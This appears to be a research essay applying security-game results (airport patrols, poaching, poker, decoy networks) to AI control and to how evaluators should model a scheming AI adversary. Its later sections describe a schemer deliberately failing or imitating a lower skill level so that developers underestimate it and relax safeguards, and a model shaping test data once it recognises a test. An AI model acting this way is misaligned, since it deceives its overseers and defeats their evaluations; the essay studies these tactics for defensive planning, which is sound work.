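defender: U_d = x × R_d + (1 − x) × P_d

Committing first can help the defender. Yang (2014), in *Human Adversaries in Security Games*, shows this with a small game in which a leader picks Up or Down and a follower picks Left or Right. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell:

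| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both players choose at once, Up always earns the leader 1 more than Down, so the follower expects Up and picks Left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits to tossing a fair coin, Left and Right are worth the same to the follower, and the leader averages 3.5 if the follower picks Right but only 1.5 if the follower picks Left. If the leader commits to playing Down 51% of the time, Right becomes better for the follower by 0.02, and the leader averages 3.49 against a perfect follower, who picks Right. But many people would not notice such a small difference, and the leader averages only 1.49 against anyone who picks Left.

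Police at Los Angeles International Airport used a system to schedule road checkpoints and dog patrols. Its central algorithm, DOBSS, finds the best plan against a perfect attacker who breaks ties in the defender's favour.

To test such plans against people, researchers made an online game with three guards and eight gates, one for each of the airport's terminals. Players see the chance of a guard at each gate and what both sides could win or lose there, then choose one gate to open. In one example, a gate has a 59% chance of a guard, a reward of 8 and a penalty of −3, so opening it is worth 0.41 × 8 − 0.59 × 3 = 1.51 points on average.

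In *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) recruited players from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. They paid the players 50 cents plus a cent for each point. In the main experiment, players earned an average bonus of $1.45 over 40 games.

### How the defences differ

A made-up game with one guard and two gates shows how the main defences differ. The defender has far more to lose at gate A than at gate B, but the attacker finds gate A only somewhat more tempting.

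| | Attacker's reward | Attacker's penalty | Defender's reward | Defender's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate A | 6 | −2 | 2 | −10 |
| Gate B | 4 | −2 | 2 | −1 |

The next table shows where each defence puts the guard and how the defender does on average. The last column is for an attacker who follows the quantal response formula with λ = 0.76.

| Defence | Chance of a guard at A | Result if the attacker picks B | Result if the attacker picks A | Average against the noisy attacker |
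|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOBSS | 57% | 0.29 | −3.14 | −1.43 |
| COBRA (ε = 1) | 64% | 0.07 | −2.29 | −0.68 |
| MATCH (β = 1) | 69% | −0.07 | −1.72 | −0.44 |
| BRQR (λ = 0.76) | 75% | −0.24 | −1.04 | −0.35 |
| Maximin | 80% | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |

Under DOBSS, the guard is at gate A just often enough to make the two gates equally attractive to the attacker, and the defender relies on the attacker choosing B. This gives the best result in the table if the attacker chooses B and by far the worst if not.

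COBRA assumes the attacker might choose any target worth nearly as much as the best one. The defender sets a margin, ε, and prepares for the most damaging choice within it. In this example, she guards gate A until it is worth one point less than gate B. This does not protect her against larger mistakes. The full version of COBRA also allows for attackers who misjudge the guards' probabilities because they have had little chance to watch.

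In BRQR ("best response to quantal response"), the defender assumes a value of λ, predicts how often the attacker will choose each target, and picks the plan with the best average result. BRQR has to come first in the last column because the attacker there has exactly the λ the defender assumed.

With MATCH, the defender plans for a perfect attacker but requires that any mistake by the attacker lower her payoff by no more than β times as much as it lowers the attacker's. She does not predict how often the attacker errs. In the example, an attacker who picks gate A instead of gate B loses 1.66 points, so with β = 1 the defender loses no more than 1.66 points as a result.

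Maximin gives the defender the best guaranteed result whatever the attacker does.

At β = 0, MATCH gives the same guarantee as Maximin, and at a high enough β it becomes the plan for a perfect attacker. Setting λ to 0 instead assumes that the attacker chooses at random, so a defender who lowers λ because she is unsure about the attacker is making another specific assumption, and not necessarily a cautious one.

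In this example, the attacker's mistakes can hurt the defender only because the two sides value the gates differently. Yang and colleagues point out that in a zero-sum game, DOBSS, COBRA and Maximin all produce the same plan. A defender using that plan can only gain from an attacker's mistakes. Scoring a red team only on the harm it causes treats control as zero-sum, and so ignores the possibility that a model pursuing its own goal does more damage by making a mistake than by succeeding.

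### Prediction against robustness

Yang and colleagues introduced BRQR in 2011 and tested it more fully in 2013. They didn't use a level-k model because the attacker sees the defender's plan and doesn't need to guess it. They used seven payoff structures, each a different set of rewards and penalties for the eight gates, and at least 80 people played each game.

BRQR did significantly better than Maximin in all seven structures, than DOBSS in six and than COBRA in five. The other differences were not significant. Yang and colleagues tried BRQR with λ at 0.76 and at 0.55, values they had fitted to two groups of players, and it did about equally well with both. Defences based on prospect theory, in which people overrate small probabilities and feel losses more strongly than gains, mostly did worse.

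In 2012 Pita, John and colleagues challenged this result in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, using a much larger set of games. They introduced MATCH and compared it with BRQR in 104 payoff structures, with 363 people playing 8,823 games. They took four of the structures from the earlier research, where the two defences were very similar, and chose the other 100 to cover a wide range of differences between the defences. MATCH did significantly better in 42 of those 100 and BRQR in 6, with no significant difference in the other 52. Pita and colleagues had left β at 1 rather than tuning it.

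BRQR seems to have performed poorly because its predictions were wrong. A statistical test rejected the predicted pattern of attacks in 83 of the 100 structures. If the formula predicts that people will rarely attack a gate, BRQR leaves that gate nearly unguarded, and the defender loses heavily if they attack it anyway.

A bad estimate of λ can't fully explain why BRQR lost to MATCH in those games, which used λ = 0.75. Pita and colleagues took 15 of the structures in which MATCH had won and fitted a separate λ to the attacks in each. The estimates ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, although the players came from the same website and the game had the same rules. Even with these fitted values, a statistical test rejected the quantal response predictions in all 15 structures. When 41 people played against the revised plans, MATCH was still significantly better in 8 structures and BRQR in none. This retest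 can't show how a tuned BRQR would do in general, because it included only structures that BRQR had already lost.

### Changing what the attacker values

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the noisy choice but replaced the expected payoff. They ran experiments with 547 people, who played 11,102 games in total. In their model, how attractive a gate looks is a weighted sum of three numbers on the screen:

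attractiveness = −9.85 × (chance of a guard) + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty

They estimated the weights from 33 people playing ten games, then put this sum into the quantal response formula with λ set to 1. With these weights, a 10-percentage-point rise in the chance of a guard deters people as much as a drop of about 2.7 points in the reward. This trade-off is the same at every gate, whereas in an expected payoff the extra risk matters more when more is at stake. People may well have used such a shortcut instead of multiplying probabilities by payoffs.

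The new model's predictions passed the statistical test in 51% of the 100 structures from the MATCH study, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response. Adding the defender's reward and penalty to the model's sum did not improve its predictions.

SU-BRQR is the defender's best response to this model. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with MATCH in 22 payoff structures with different players, game sizes and weights. The last three columns show the number of statistically significant differences.

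| Attackers | Source of the weights | SU-BRQR better | Neither | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online players, 8 gates | Online players, 8 gates | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 gates | Online players, 8 gates | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online players, 24 gates | Online players, 8 gates | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online players, 24 gates | Online players, 24 gates | 11 | 10 | 1 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude from the 13-to-1 result that predicting human attackers is worthwhile after all. But MATCH also improved when they gave it the same information. A version that measured the attacker's losses by the weighted sum did better than the original MATCH in 11 structures and worse in 3. When they also used the model to choose β, SU-BRQR did better than MATCH in only 5 structures and worse in 3. Much of the benefit therefore came from knowing what attackers look at, which a defender can use without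 relying on a prediction of every choice.

### Experts and larger games

The 27 intelligence experts were current or former members of an elite Israeli military intelligence unit. Nguyen and colleagues used them as stand-ins for capable adversaries. SU-BRQR did better than DOBSS against them in all 22 structures, and the difference was significant in 19. Even these players therefore did not choose as a perfect attacker would.

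To compare the two groups, the researchers went back to ordinary quantal response and estimated a λ of 0.77 for the online players and 0.91 for the experts. In the earlier example with options worth 6, 4 and 1, the online players would pick the best option 81% of the time and the experts 85%. The experts earned more than the online players in 34 of 44 games, but significantly more in only 9.

This gap is small for such different groups, perhaps partly because the game gave the experts little chance to use their training. Everything relevant was on the screen, and each game took a single choice. Nguyen and colleagues also discarded online players who missed an obviously best gate in two trivial games, which removed some of the most careless attackers and probably raised the online players' λ.

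The weights changed more noticeably than λ:

| Attackers | Chance of a guard | Reward | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online players, 8 gates | −9.85 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 gates | −11.0 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Online players, 24 gates | −15.29 | 0.53 | 0.34 |

The chance of a guard mattered most in all three cases, but the experts gave penalties more than twice the weight that online players did. Online players' weights also changed when the game grew to 24 gates and nine guards, although the share of gates with a guard stayed the same. SU-BRQR's lead over MATCH shrank in the larger game with the old weights, but recovered when Nguyen and colleagues fitted new ones to 388 choices from that game. They had too little access to the experts to repeat this with them.

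A defender can therefore reuse a rough ranking of what attackers care about more safely than the exact weights. Even the outdated weights did better than MATCH overall, but by a smaller margin. An evaluator who fitted a model of an AI adversary on short tasks would have reason to expect a similar drift on longer ones.

### Attackers who adapt

In the games so far, each choice was independent of the others. But a real attacker may try again after seeing what worked, and the defender may revise her plan after seeing the attacks. *A Game of Thrones* (Kar, Fang and colleagues, 2015) studied this with a five-round poaching game. Players placed a snare in one of 25 areas of a wildlife park, nine of which had a ranger. Each full game took over two weeks on average, and about 38 people completed all five rounds for each defence.

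Players adapted to their results, choosing a similar kind of area in the next round 75% of the time after a success and 52% of the time after a failure. Areas counted as similar if they had similar numbers of animals, chances of a ranger, penalties and distances from the start.

The defender had no data at the start, so she used Maximin in the first round and fitted a model to the attacks before each later one. The original weighted-sum model gave a positive weight to the chance of a ranger, as if rangers attracted poachers. A defender who followed it would have placed her rangers in fixed spots and left other areas permanently open. Kar and colleagues traced the problem to how people perceive probabilities, and corrected it by adjusting the model so that low and medium chances of a ranger counted as smaller than they were and high chances as larger.

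Another likely cause is that Maximin puts more rangers where there are more animals, so after one round it is hard to tell how much each affected where people went. More players in the same round would not have solved this. Kar and colleagues make the related point that the early data covered too few kinds of situation for a reliable model, however many attacks it included.

Even the corrected models did significantly worse than Maximin in the second round. In a park with most animals near the edges, the defender's average result was −5.26 with the corrected weighted-sum model and −0.18 with Maximin. In a park with most animals near the centre, the corrected weighted-sum model took all five rounds to make up its early losses. The other two established models never made up their early losses in either park. The worst of them was the basis for software intended to plan real ranger patrols.

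Kar and colleagues' own model, SHARP, takes past successes and failures into account. It gives each kind of area a score:

(successes − failures) / (successes + failures)

An area type with six successes and two failures scores 0.5. SHARP then increases the weight on animals there and reduces the weights on rangers and distance. It applies a quarter of this adjustment after the first round and the full adjustment after the fourth, so a score of 0.5 changes the weights by 12.5% after the first round. Area types that nobody has encountered yet get their scores from the most similar types.

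SHARP did better than the other models in every round. In the second round in the park with animals near the edges, though, its result was −0.10, barely above Maximin's −0.18. Using a bad model that early hurt the defender far more than using a good one helped her.

### Real poachers

*Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* (Kar, Ford and colleagues, 2017) tested whether models could predict which of 2,522 grid squares in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park poachers would attack. It used rangers' records of signs of poaching from 2003 to 2015.

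The leading model, CAPTURE, came from the same family as quantal response and estimated both the chance of an attack and the chance that rangers would notice one. The researchers' alternative, INTERCEPT, took a majority vote among five decision trees, which sort squares by a series of simple questions about features such as terrain, animal density and distance to a road. In the table, precision is the share of flagged squares that had recorded attacks, and recall is the share of attacked squares that the model flagged.

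| Model | Precision, 2014 | Recall, 2014 | Precision, 2015 | Recall, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTURE | 25% | 39% | 13% | 63% |
| CAPTURE, using only earlier patrols | 8% | 48% | 11% | 57% |
| INTERCEPT | 37% | 45% | 63% | 41% |

The middle row is the fairer test of forecasting, because a forecaster can't use data on patrols that haven't happened yet. CAPTURE sometimes rated attacks as nearly certain in 80% of the park, which is useless to rangers who can visit only a small part of the park.

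These results are stronger evidence against complicated models fitted to sparse data than against the idea that poachers choose noisily. Rangers miss many snares, so a square with no recorded attack may still have had one. CAPTURE's fitting procedure also favored predicting what rangers would observe over predicting attacks. INTERCEPT's lead may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers compared 193 variants of 41 models and seem to have chosen the final combination using results from the same test years.

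INTERCEPT also had a month-long trial in the park. Rangers patrolled two areas of about nine square kilometres each that the model had flagged and they had rarely visited. They found a poached elephant, a roll of elephant snares and ten antelope snares that poachers had not yet set. They recorded 25 signs of illegal activity, compared with a historical average of 2.28 a month in and around those areas. Nineteen of the 25 were signs of trespassing, and the old average was probably low partly because rangers seldom went there. A later trial by Gholami and Ford offered a better comparison. Rangers found more snares and snared animals where their model predicted more poaching than where it predicted less. In *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019) then planned patrols that allow for uncertainty in the predictions.

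### From human attackers to AI models

The structure of the security game suits AI control fairly well because developers choose safeguards first, and most control research assumes that the model knows them. The model may also value outcomes differently from its developers, so a defence that works very well against a perfect adversary could do badly against one that makes small mistakes.

Most of the conditions that made it practical to predict poachers' behaviour don't hold for AI models. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (De Nittis and Trovò, 2018) lists several of these conditions: there are many poachers, and they attack often, do little surveillance beforehand, and leave more data than people who attack airports. Developers have no comparable record of real sabotage by scheming models. They can collect thousands of choices in tests, which nobody can do with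 terrorists, but a model that recognises a test can deliberately shape the data.

Experimenters also knew what their attackers wanted because they set the rewards, which nobody can do for a model with a hidden aim. Yang could at least argue that online players are reasonable substitutes for criminals and terrorists, citing research that finds most terrorists psychologically normal. There is no such argument for using people's λ, or the weights they give to risk and reward, as estimates for an AI model.

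BRQR's advantage over Maximin also depends on how many independent attackers the defender faces. In the two-gate example, BRQR does better on average because only about 13% of attacks hit gate A. If many separate attackers make their own mistakes, the defender can expect roughly that average. But a defender who faces copies of one model can't rely on it, because the copies may all make the same mistake. If they all wrongly prefer gate A, the defender gets −1.04 every time with BRQR, compared with −0.40 with Maximin.

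Finally, the defenders in these games could lose rounds without serious harm while they learned. Kar, Fang and colleagues warn that even in conservation, heavy losses in the first rounds might wipe out an animal population before the model of the attackers improves. Adaptive methods make sense for an AI model's minor misbehaviour, where developers can detect a failure, repair the damage and update their estimates. But if an attempt could cause a catastrophe, developers may not get a chance to use a better estimate afterwards.

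## What it costs to assume too little or too much

Developers who underestimate a scheming model's strategic ability may rely on safeguards that fail, while overestimating it may lead them to add safeguards they don't need or shelve a model that was safe enough to use. Control researchers have mostly preferred to overestimate, because they reason that a perfect adversary does at least as much harm as an imperfect one. That is true only under certain conditions, and one of them failed in the airport and poaching games because the attacker and the defender valued the targets differently.

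### When a perfect adversary gives an upper bound

Suppose a company has fixed its safeguards, and a scheming model has n options, where option j would do an expected harm of h_j. If the model picks option j with probability P_j, the expected harm is

P_1 h_1 + P_2 h_2 + … + P_n h_n ≤ the largest h_j

because an average can't exceed the largest number in it. An adversary that wants to do harm and never errs picks the option with the largest h_j every time. Noise, shallow reasoning, a short planning horizon and an inconsistent aim all change the probabilities, but no set of probabilities can push the average above that maximum. An evaluator who knows the maximum has an upper bound on the harm without knowing anything about the model's weaknesses.

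*A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games* (Azim and Abdallah, 2024) describes a game in which a defender divides a budget between two sites, and an attacker who can see the division attacks one of them. The attacker gains what the defender loses. In one version, spending r on a site cuts the chance of a successful attack there to e^(−r). Suppose the budget is 4, and a successful attack causes a loss of 1 at site 1 or 2 at site 2. If the defender splits the budget equally, a perfect attacker attacks site 2 and the expected loss is 0.27. An attacker who picks a site at random causes an average loss of 0.20. The defender does best by spending about 1.65 on site 1 and 2.35 on site 2. The expected loss is then 0.19 whichever site is attacked, so the attacker's skill makes no difference.

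The bound applies to one set of safeguards at a time, so a developer can't use it to determine which of two sets would work better against the adversary it actually faces.

### Choosing between two defences

Suppose a developer can use only one of two defences, X or Y, and each leaves the adversary three options. The adversary tries to do as much harm as possible.

| | Harm from each option | Average harm from random choice | Harm from a perfect chooser |
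|---|---|---|---|
| Defence X | 7, 2, 2 | 3.67 | 7 |
| Defence Y | 5, 4.5, 4.5 | 4.67 | 5 |

X blocks two routes well but leaves a gap in the third, while Y is mediocre on all three. Expected harm is 1 higher under Y than under X if the adversary picks a route at random, and 2 higher under X than under Y if it picks perfectly. If q is the probability that the adversary picks perfectly rather than at random, the expected harm is 3.67 + 3.33q under X and 4.67 + 0.33q under Y. X is therefore the better choice only if the developer thinks q is less than one third.

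Making X's worst outcome worse lowers this threshold quickly:

| Harm from X's worst option | X is better if the chance of a perfect chooser is below |
|---|---|
| 7 | 33% |
| 8 | 18% |
| 9 | 8% |
| 10 or more | Never |

If the worst outcome has a harm of 10, even a random adversary does as much harm under X as under Y, because it picks the worst option a third of the time. A real adversary might find that option much less often. But if the worst outcome has a harm of 1,000, X can be better only if the adversary takes that option in fewer than about 0.3% of its attempts, because the harm under Y is never more than 5. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, an evaluator would need roughly 1,000 test attempts in which the model never took the worst option, and the model would have to behave in those tests as it would in real work.

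An adversary also doesn't have to be very skilled for Y to be the better choice. If it follows the quantal response formula with harm as its payoff, X and Y (with the original figures) do equally well at a λ of about 0.17. The online players in the gate-guarding experiments had a λ of about 0.77. If a unit of harm mattered to an adversary as much as a point did to them, an adversary with that λ would choose X's worst option 96% of the time, and the average harm would be 6.8 under X and 4.7 under Y. It would still make some mistakes, but too few to justify choosing X.

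### When the adversary wants something else

The bound assumes that the adversary chooses its actions by the evaluator's measure of harm. A scheming model might instead want extra computing time for its own project. Taking it from idle machines is worth 6 to the model and does 2 units of harm. Taking it from machines that hold a hospital's records does 9 units of harm but is worth only 5 to the model, because someone would notice sooner.

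A perfect chooser uses the idle machines and does 2 units of harm. A model with a λ of 1 picks the hospital's machines 27% of the time and does 3.9 units on average, while a random chooser averages 5.5. The perfect chooser does the least harm of the three, so an evaluator who reported its figure as the worst case would understate the possible harm.

The evaluator can recover the upper bound by asking the red team for the most harmful option. That gives 9, which holds for a model with any aim and any level of skill. But 9 may be far too high, since a model that wants computing time has no reason to prefer the hospital's machines. If the red team instead plays a model with a specific aim, the figure is more realistic but no longer a guaranteed upper bound, because the guess about the aim may be wrong and the model's mistakes can increase the harm.

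*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a simulation of computer security. A defender places a decoy on one machine in a network, chosen at random with set probabilities. The attacker knows the probabilities but not where the decoy is, and picks one machine to attack. If the attacker hits the decoy, the defender gains in proportion to that machine's value to the attacker. Otherwise, the defender loses in proportion to the attacked machine's value to the defender. Placing a decoy or attacking also lowers the payoff of the side that does it. The researchers based the payoffs on published severity scores for eight real security flaws, and the two sides value the machines differently.

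For a network of eight machines, they worked out the defender's best plan against attackers with different values of λ, and how well that plan would do:

| Attacker's λ | Defender's average result |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | −47.34 |
| 0.5 | −51.19 |
| 2 | −49.88 |
| Perfect attacker | −48.94 |

A moderately confused attacker did the most damage. The defender knew the attacker's skill level, λ, in every row and planned for it, so misjudging it doesn't explain the result. This couldn't happen in a zero-sum game, because the defender could keep its plan for a perfect attacker, and a confused attacker would do no more harm against that plan than a perfect one. In this network, a nearly random attacker wastes many attacks on machines that matter little. A moderately confused attacker mostly goes for valuable machines but is harder to predict than a perfect one, and some of its mistakes probably hurt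 the defender more than the attacker's best choice would have. The effect is small here, about 2 points or 5%, but it shows that the most skilled attacker need not be the most damaging.

### Ties in the defender's favour

Planners who assume a perfect attacker often also assume that the attacker will choose, among equally good targets, the one that is best for the defender. DOBSS, which was used at Los Angeles airport, relied on this assumption. Rahman and colleagues proved that it can make a plan look better than it is.

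Suppose three targets are equally attractive to the attacker, and the defender would lose 4, 6 or 8 depending on which is attacked. The usual assumption is that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, so the defender expects to lose 4, but the attacker has no reason to do this. Under the quantal response formula, options with equal payoffs have equal probabilities at every λ, so even an almost perfect attacker picks each target a third of the time and the defender loses 6 on average. If the attacker broke ties to hurt the defender, the loss would be 8.

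The general proof takes the same steps. As λ grows, the chance that the attacker picks anything outside the tied group shrinks to zero, and the attacker's choices within the group stay evenly spread. The defender therefore gets the average of the tied results. The plan overstates its own value by

the best tied result for the defender − the average of the tied results

which is zero only if the defender doesn't care which of the tied targets the attacker picks.

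Ties are common in these plans because a planner protects the attacker's favourite target until the next one is just as attractive, then protects both until a third catches up, and so on. The standard defence of the assumption is that the defender can shift the plan very slightly to make the attacker strictly prefer the convenient target. But a slight shift has very little effect on a noisy attacker. If λ is 2, the convenient target must be worth 1.15 points more to the attacker than another for the attacker to pick it ten times as often. In the Up-and-Down game, where the leader shifted the odds by one percentage point to break a tie, a follower with a λ of 0.77 would pick Right only 50.4% of the time, and the leader would average 2.50 instead of 3.49.

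Rahman and colleagues measured the effect in a 16-machine network that included backup copies of some machines. The plan for a perfect attacker left five machines tied and was expected to give the defender −76.92, but against noisy attackers it gave between −77.41 and −77.45. They compared it with plans for a noisy attacker, pairing each of six assumed values of λ, from 0.5 to 50, with each of the same six as the attacker's true λ. Across two networks and two versions of the severity scores, this made 144 combinations. Planning for a noisy attacker did better in all of them, even when the assumed λ was wrong by a factor of 100.

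In the main 16-machine game, however, the advantage was only 0.03 to 0.49 points. With the older version of the severity scores, nine machines were tied, and the defender's results ranged from −63.1 to −91.7. The plan for a perfect attacker was expected to yield −63.09 but yielded about −80.

Rahman and colleagues' headline gain of 46% to 175% comes from a separate check in which they changed the game's payoffs in 25 ways. In the main game, the gain across the 144 combinations averages about 0.2%. Percentages are also a poor measure here because the zero point of a payoff scale is arbitrary. The average result in the main game improved from −77.44 to −77.25. Adding 77 to every payoff would change nobody's best choice, but the same improvement of 0.19 would then be a 43% gain, from −0.44 to −0.25.

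They also tested one fixed plan, designed for a λ of 2, against 18 attackers, most of which followed the quantal response formula or other decision rules. It beat the plan designed for a perfect attacker against 12 of them, roughly tied against 2 and lost against 4. The four losses, of 0.12 to 0.24 points, were all against attackers who always or usually chose the single best target. Against an attacker who picked the most damaging of several nearly equal targets, it won by up to 1.08 points. A defender who hedged over the whole range of λ did only about 0.03 points better on average than one who assumed a λ of 2.

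These results are stronger evidence against assuming that attackers break ties in the defender's favor than against assuming a perfect attacker. A planner who assumed that a perfect attacker breaks ties in the most damaging way would also have avoided overstating the plan's value. The evidence comes from one simulated case study with no real attackers. Each game lasts a single round, so neither side can learn, and both networks use the same eight flaws. The values of λ come from physical security experiments in which people played the attackers. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that the margins are modest and base their case on how consistently their method wins.

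Control evaluators can run into the same problem when a company spreads its monitoring so that several kinds of sabotage are equally likely to succeed. A schemer that cares only about success then has no reason to prefer the least harmful kind, so an evaluator who wants an upper bound on harm should assume it chooses the most harmful.

### What poker players give up for safety

Poker researchers have studied the same dilemma in repeated games. A player who notices an opponent's bad habits can win more by exploiting them, but this usually means departing from the equilibrium strategy, and a better opponent could punish that departure. A strategy's exploitability is how much worse the player would do against a perfect opponent than an equilibrium strategy guarantees.

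In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, the opponent plays rock one time in six, paper one time in three and scissors half the time. The table compares five replies.

| Rock, paper, scissors | Average gain per round against this opponent | Worst case per round |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0 | 0 |
| 40%, 30%, 30% | 0.017 | −0.1 |
| 43%, 23%, 33% | 0.05 | −0.1 |
| 67%, 0%, 33% | 0.167 | −0.33 |
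| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.167 | −1 |

The second row shows the result of playing the equilibrium strategy 90% of the time and rock the other 10%. The strategy in the third row has the same risk but earns three times as much, because it plays paper, the one losing move, less often. Always playing rock earns no more than mixing rock and scissors two to one, but it risks three times as much. A player willing to accept some risk can therefore do much better by choosing carefully which risk to take.

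Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, found a way to make this choice in a game as large as poker. The player solves an altered game in which the opponent must follow the player's model of it with probability p, and is otherwise free to play the strategy that hurts the player most. The resulting strategy, which they called a restricted Nash response, is an equilibrium strategy at p = 0 and a best response to the model at p = 1. They proved that for values of p in between, no equally or less exploitable strategy earns more against the modelled opponent. The choice between defences X and Y has the same structure, because the developer believed that the adversary was random with some probability and otherwise perfect. X was worth choosing only if that probability was above two thirds.

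They tested the method with computer programs that play two-player Texas hold'em. To model an opponent, they typically recorded five million hands and counted how often it took each action in each kind of situation. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who folds every hand loses 750. One opponent, A60, was a failed experiment that a good player could beat for over 2,000. The table shows how three strategies did against A60 and seven other programs, including the near-equilibrium program itself.

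| Strategy | Result against A60 | Worst result against the others | Average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the model of A60 | 2,170 | −701 | −142 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | 582 | −45 | 78 |
| Near-equilibrium program | 93 | 0 | 56 |

The best response won a large amount from A60 and lost heavily to every other program. Johanson and colleagues chose p for the restricted response so that its exploitability would be about 100. The restricted response kept roughly a quarter of the best response's extra winnings from A60, and its worst loss was 45, compared with 701 for the best response. When they varied p, they found that a player could usually reduce exploitability greatly by giving up a little of the gain, as in rock-paper-scissors.

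Small errors in a model of an opponent can also reduce winnings. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run. The best response to S1399 beat S1239 by 75, about 30% less than the 106 won by the best response to S1239. With restricted responses, the corresponding results were 105 and 111. The restricted response relied on weaknesses that both programs shared, while the best response also relied on quirks of the one it was built against. The difference matters for a developer who studies one version of a model and then deploys a slightly different one.

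Johanson and colleagues then built programs that switched between four counter-strategies during a match, depending on which was winning. Against two competition programs they had not modelled, the version with restricted responses won more than the near-equilibrium program did, while the version with best responses did poorly.

Poker also gives a reason not to judge a strategy only by its worst case. Davis (2015) cites extensive evidence that exploitability, a measure of a strategy's worst-case performance, can be a poor guide to results against actual opponents, because it doesn't account for how likely the worst case is. A player can therefore become less exploitable without playing better against any opponent it faces. Developers who test safeguards only against a perfect adversary can make a similar mistake, for example by neglecting safeguards that are easy to add and would stop a careless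 one. But the worst case is more likely in most control research, which assumes that the model knows the safeguards, than in poker, where few opponents know a player's strategy in advance.

### Exploiting an opponent without taking a risk

A restricted Nash response accepts some risk in exchange for a gain. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) showed that a player in a repeated zero-sum game can exploit an opponent and still be sure of earning, on average, at least what an equilibrium strategy guarantees. Ganzfried and Sandholm had previously conjectured that such risk-free exploitation was impossible.

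The method depends on what they call gifts. An opponent gives a gift by making a choice that loses even against an equilibrium strategy. The player keeps an account of the gifts received, and may take a risk in the next round only if the account would cover the worst case. If k is the balance and v is the amount that equilibrium play guarantees per round, then after each round

new k = old k + the round's result − v

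In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, nobody can give a gift, because every move breaks even against the equilibrium strategy, so any attempt to exploit the opponent carries a risk. If the rules also let a player forfeit a round and lose 1 point, an opponent who forfeits once gives the other player 1 point. That player can then play rock with certainty for one round, or the 43-23-33 mixture for ten rounds, and still expect to break even in the worst case.

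In poker, a player often can't see which cards the opponent held or what else it might have done. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, describe a cautious version of the account. After each hand, the player assumes that the opponent was using the most damaging strategy consistent with the observed moves and cards, and counts only the gain that remains. Nobody can calculate an exact equilibrium for the largest poker games, so the player in their version starts from an approximate equilibrium strategy and is guaranteed to do no worse than that strategy's worst case. The guarantee is weaker if the approximation is poor, but this version works in games too large for the original method.

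Learning about an opponent can also be risky, because a player may have to try unusual moves to see how the opponent reacts. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) limits how far the worst case of any plan, including an experiment, may fall below that of the starting strategy. Developers who relax a safeguard to see what a model does are running this kind of experiment, and could limit its worst case in the same way.

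These guarantees are for zero-sum games. When the two sides' aims are not directly opposed, the method in Damer and Gini's *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* lets a player set its confidence in its prediction of the opponent separately from the risk it will tolerate if that prediction is wrong. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) extends the idea behind the restricted Nash response to such games and to games with more than two players. A developer who is, for example, 90% confident that a model is careless could use either approach to plan around that belief while rejecting any plan that does badly if the model isn't careless.

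The account of gifts is harder to apply to AI control. It works in poker because winnings and losses are both counted in chips, so a player who has won 100 chips through an opponent's blunders can lose 100 and be no worse off than at the start. A company that catches a hundred clumsy attempts to misuse computing time has gained some information about its model, but nothing that would offset a catastrophe. If the company treated those failures as credit and relaxed its safeguards, a patient schemer could benefit from failing at things it didn't care about.

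## Adversaries that pretend to be weaker than they are

A schemer that fails on purpose at things it doesn't care about also distorts the evidence about its skill. Researchers who fit λ or count levels of reasoning assume that an adversary's past choices are representative of its later ones. An adversary that knows about the estimate can deliberately make worse choices so that researchers underestimate its skill.

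### Imitating a lower λ

*Decoding the Imitation Security Game* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2020) shows how an attacker in a Stackelberg security game could pretend to be weaker than it is. The defender records past attacks, fits λ to them and plans for an attacker with that λ, as in BRQR. The attacker is actually perfectly rational and knows what the defender is doing. It picks a false value of λ and always attacks each target as often as an attacker with that λ would. The defender's estimate settles on the false value, and she adopts a defence designed for a careless attacker.

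Their example has one guard and two targets. The defender's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Attack on target 1 | Attack on target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at target 1 | 10, 1 | −100, 0 |
| Guard at target 2 | −20, 10 | 1, −1 |

Target 1 is worth more to the attacker wherever the guard is, so a perfectly rational attacker always attacks it. A defender who expects this keeps the guard there and gets 10, while the attacker gets 1. If the attacker instead picks targets by tossing a coin, the defender estimates λ at 0. Leaving the guard at target 1 would then lose her 45 on average, because she would gain 10 from half of the attacks and lose 100 from the other half. She moves the guard to target 2, which limits her average loss to 9.5, and the attacker's average payoff rises to 4.5.

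An attacker does better by imitating a λ of 0.1 than by tossing a coin, which wastes half of the attacks on the guarded target. This attacker still looks careless enough for the defender to leave target 1 open almost all the time, but attacks it about three-quarters of the time. The last row of this table shows an attacker who tosses coins only until the defender has moved the guard.

| Attacker's behaviour | Attacker's average | Defender's average |
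|---|---|---|
| Best-responds honestly | 1 | 10 |
| Imitates λ = 0 | 4.5 | −9.5 |
| Imitates λ = 0.1 | 7.0 | −14.7 |
| Imitates λ = 0, then best-responds | 10 | −20 |

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues also simulated random games with 20 to 100 targets, in which the attacker gained a lot from imitation and the defender lost a lot. The best λ for the attacker to fake was usually low, and it rose as the two sides' payoffs came closer to being exact opposites.

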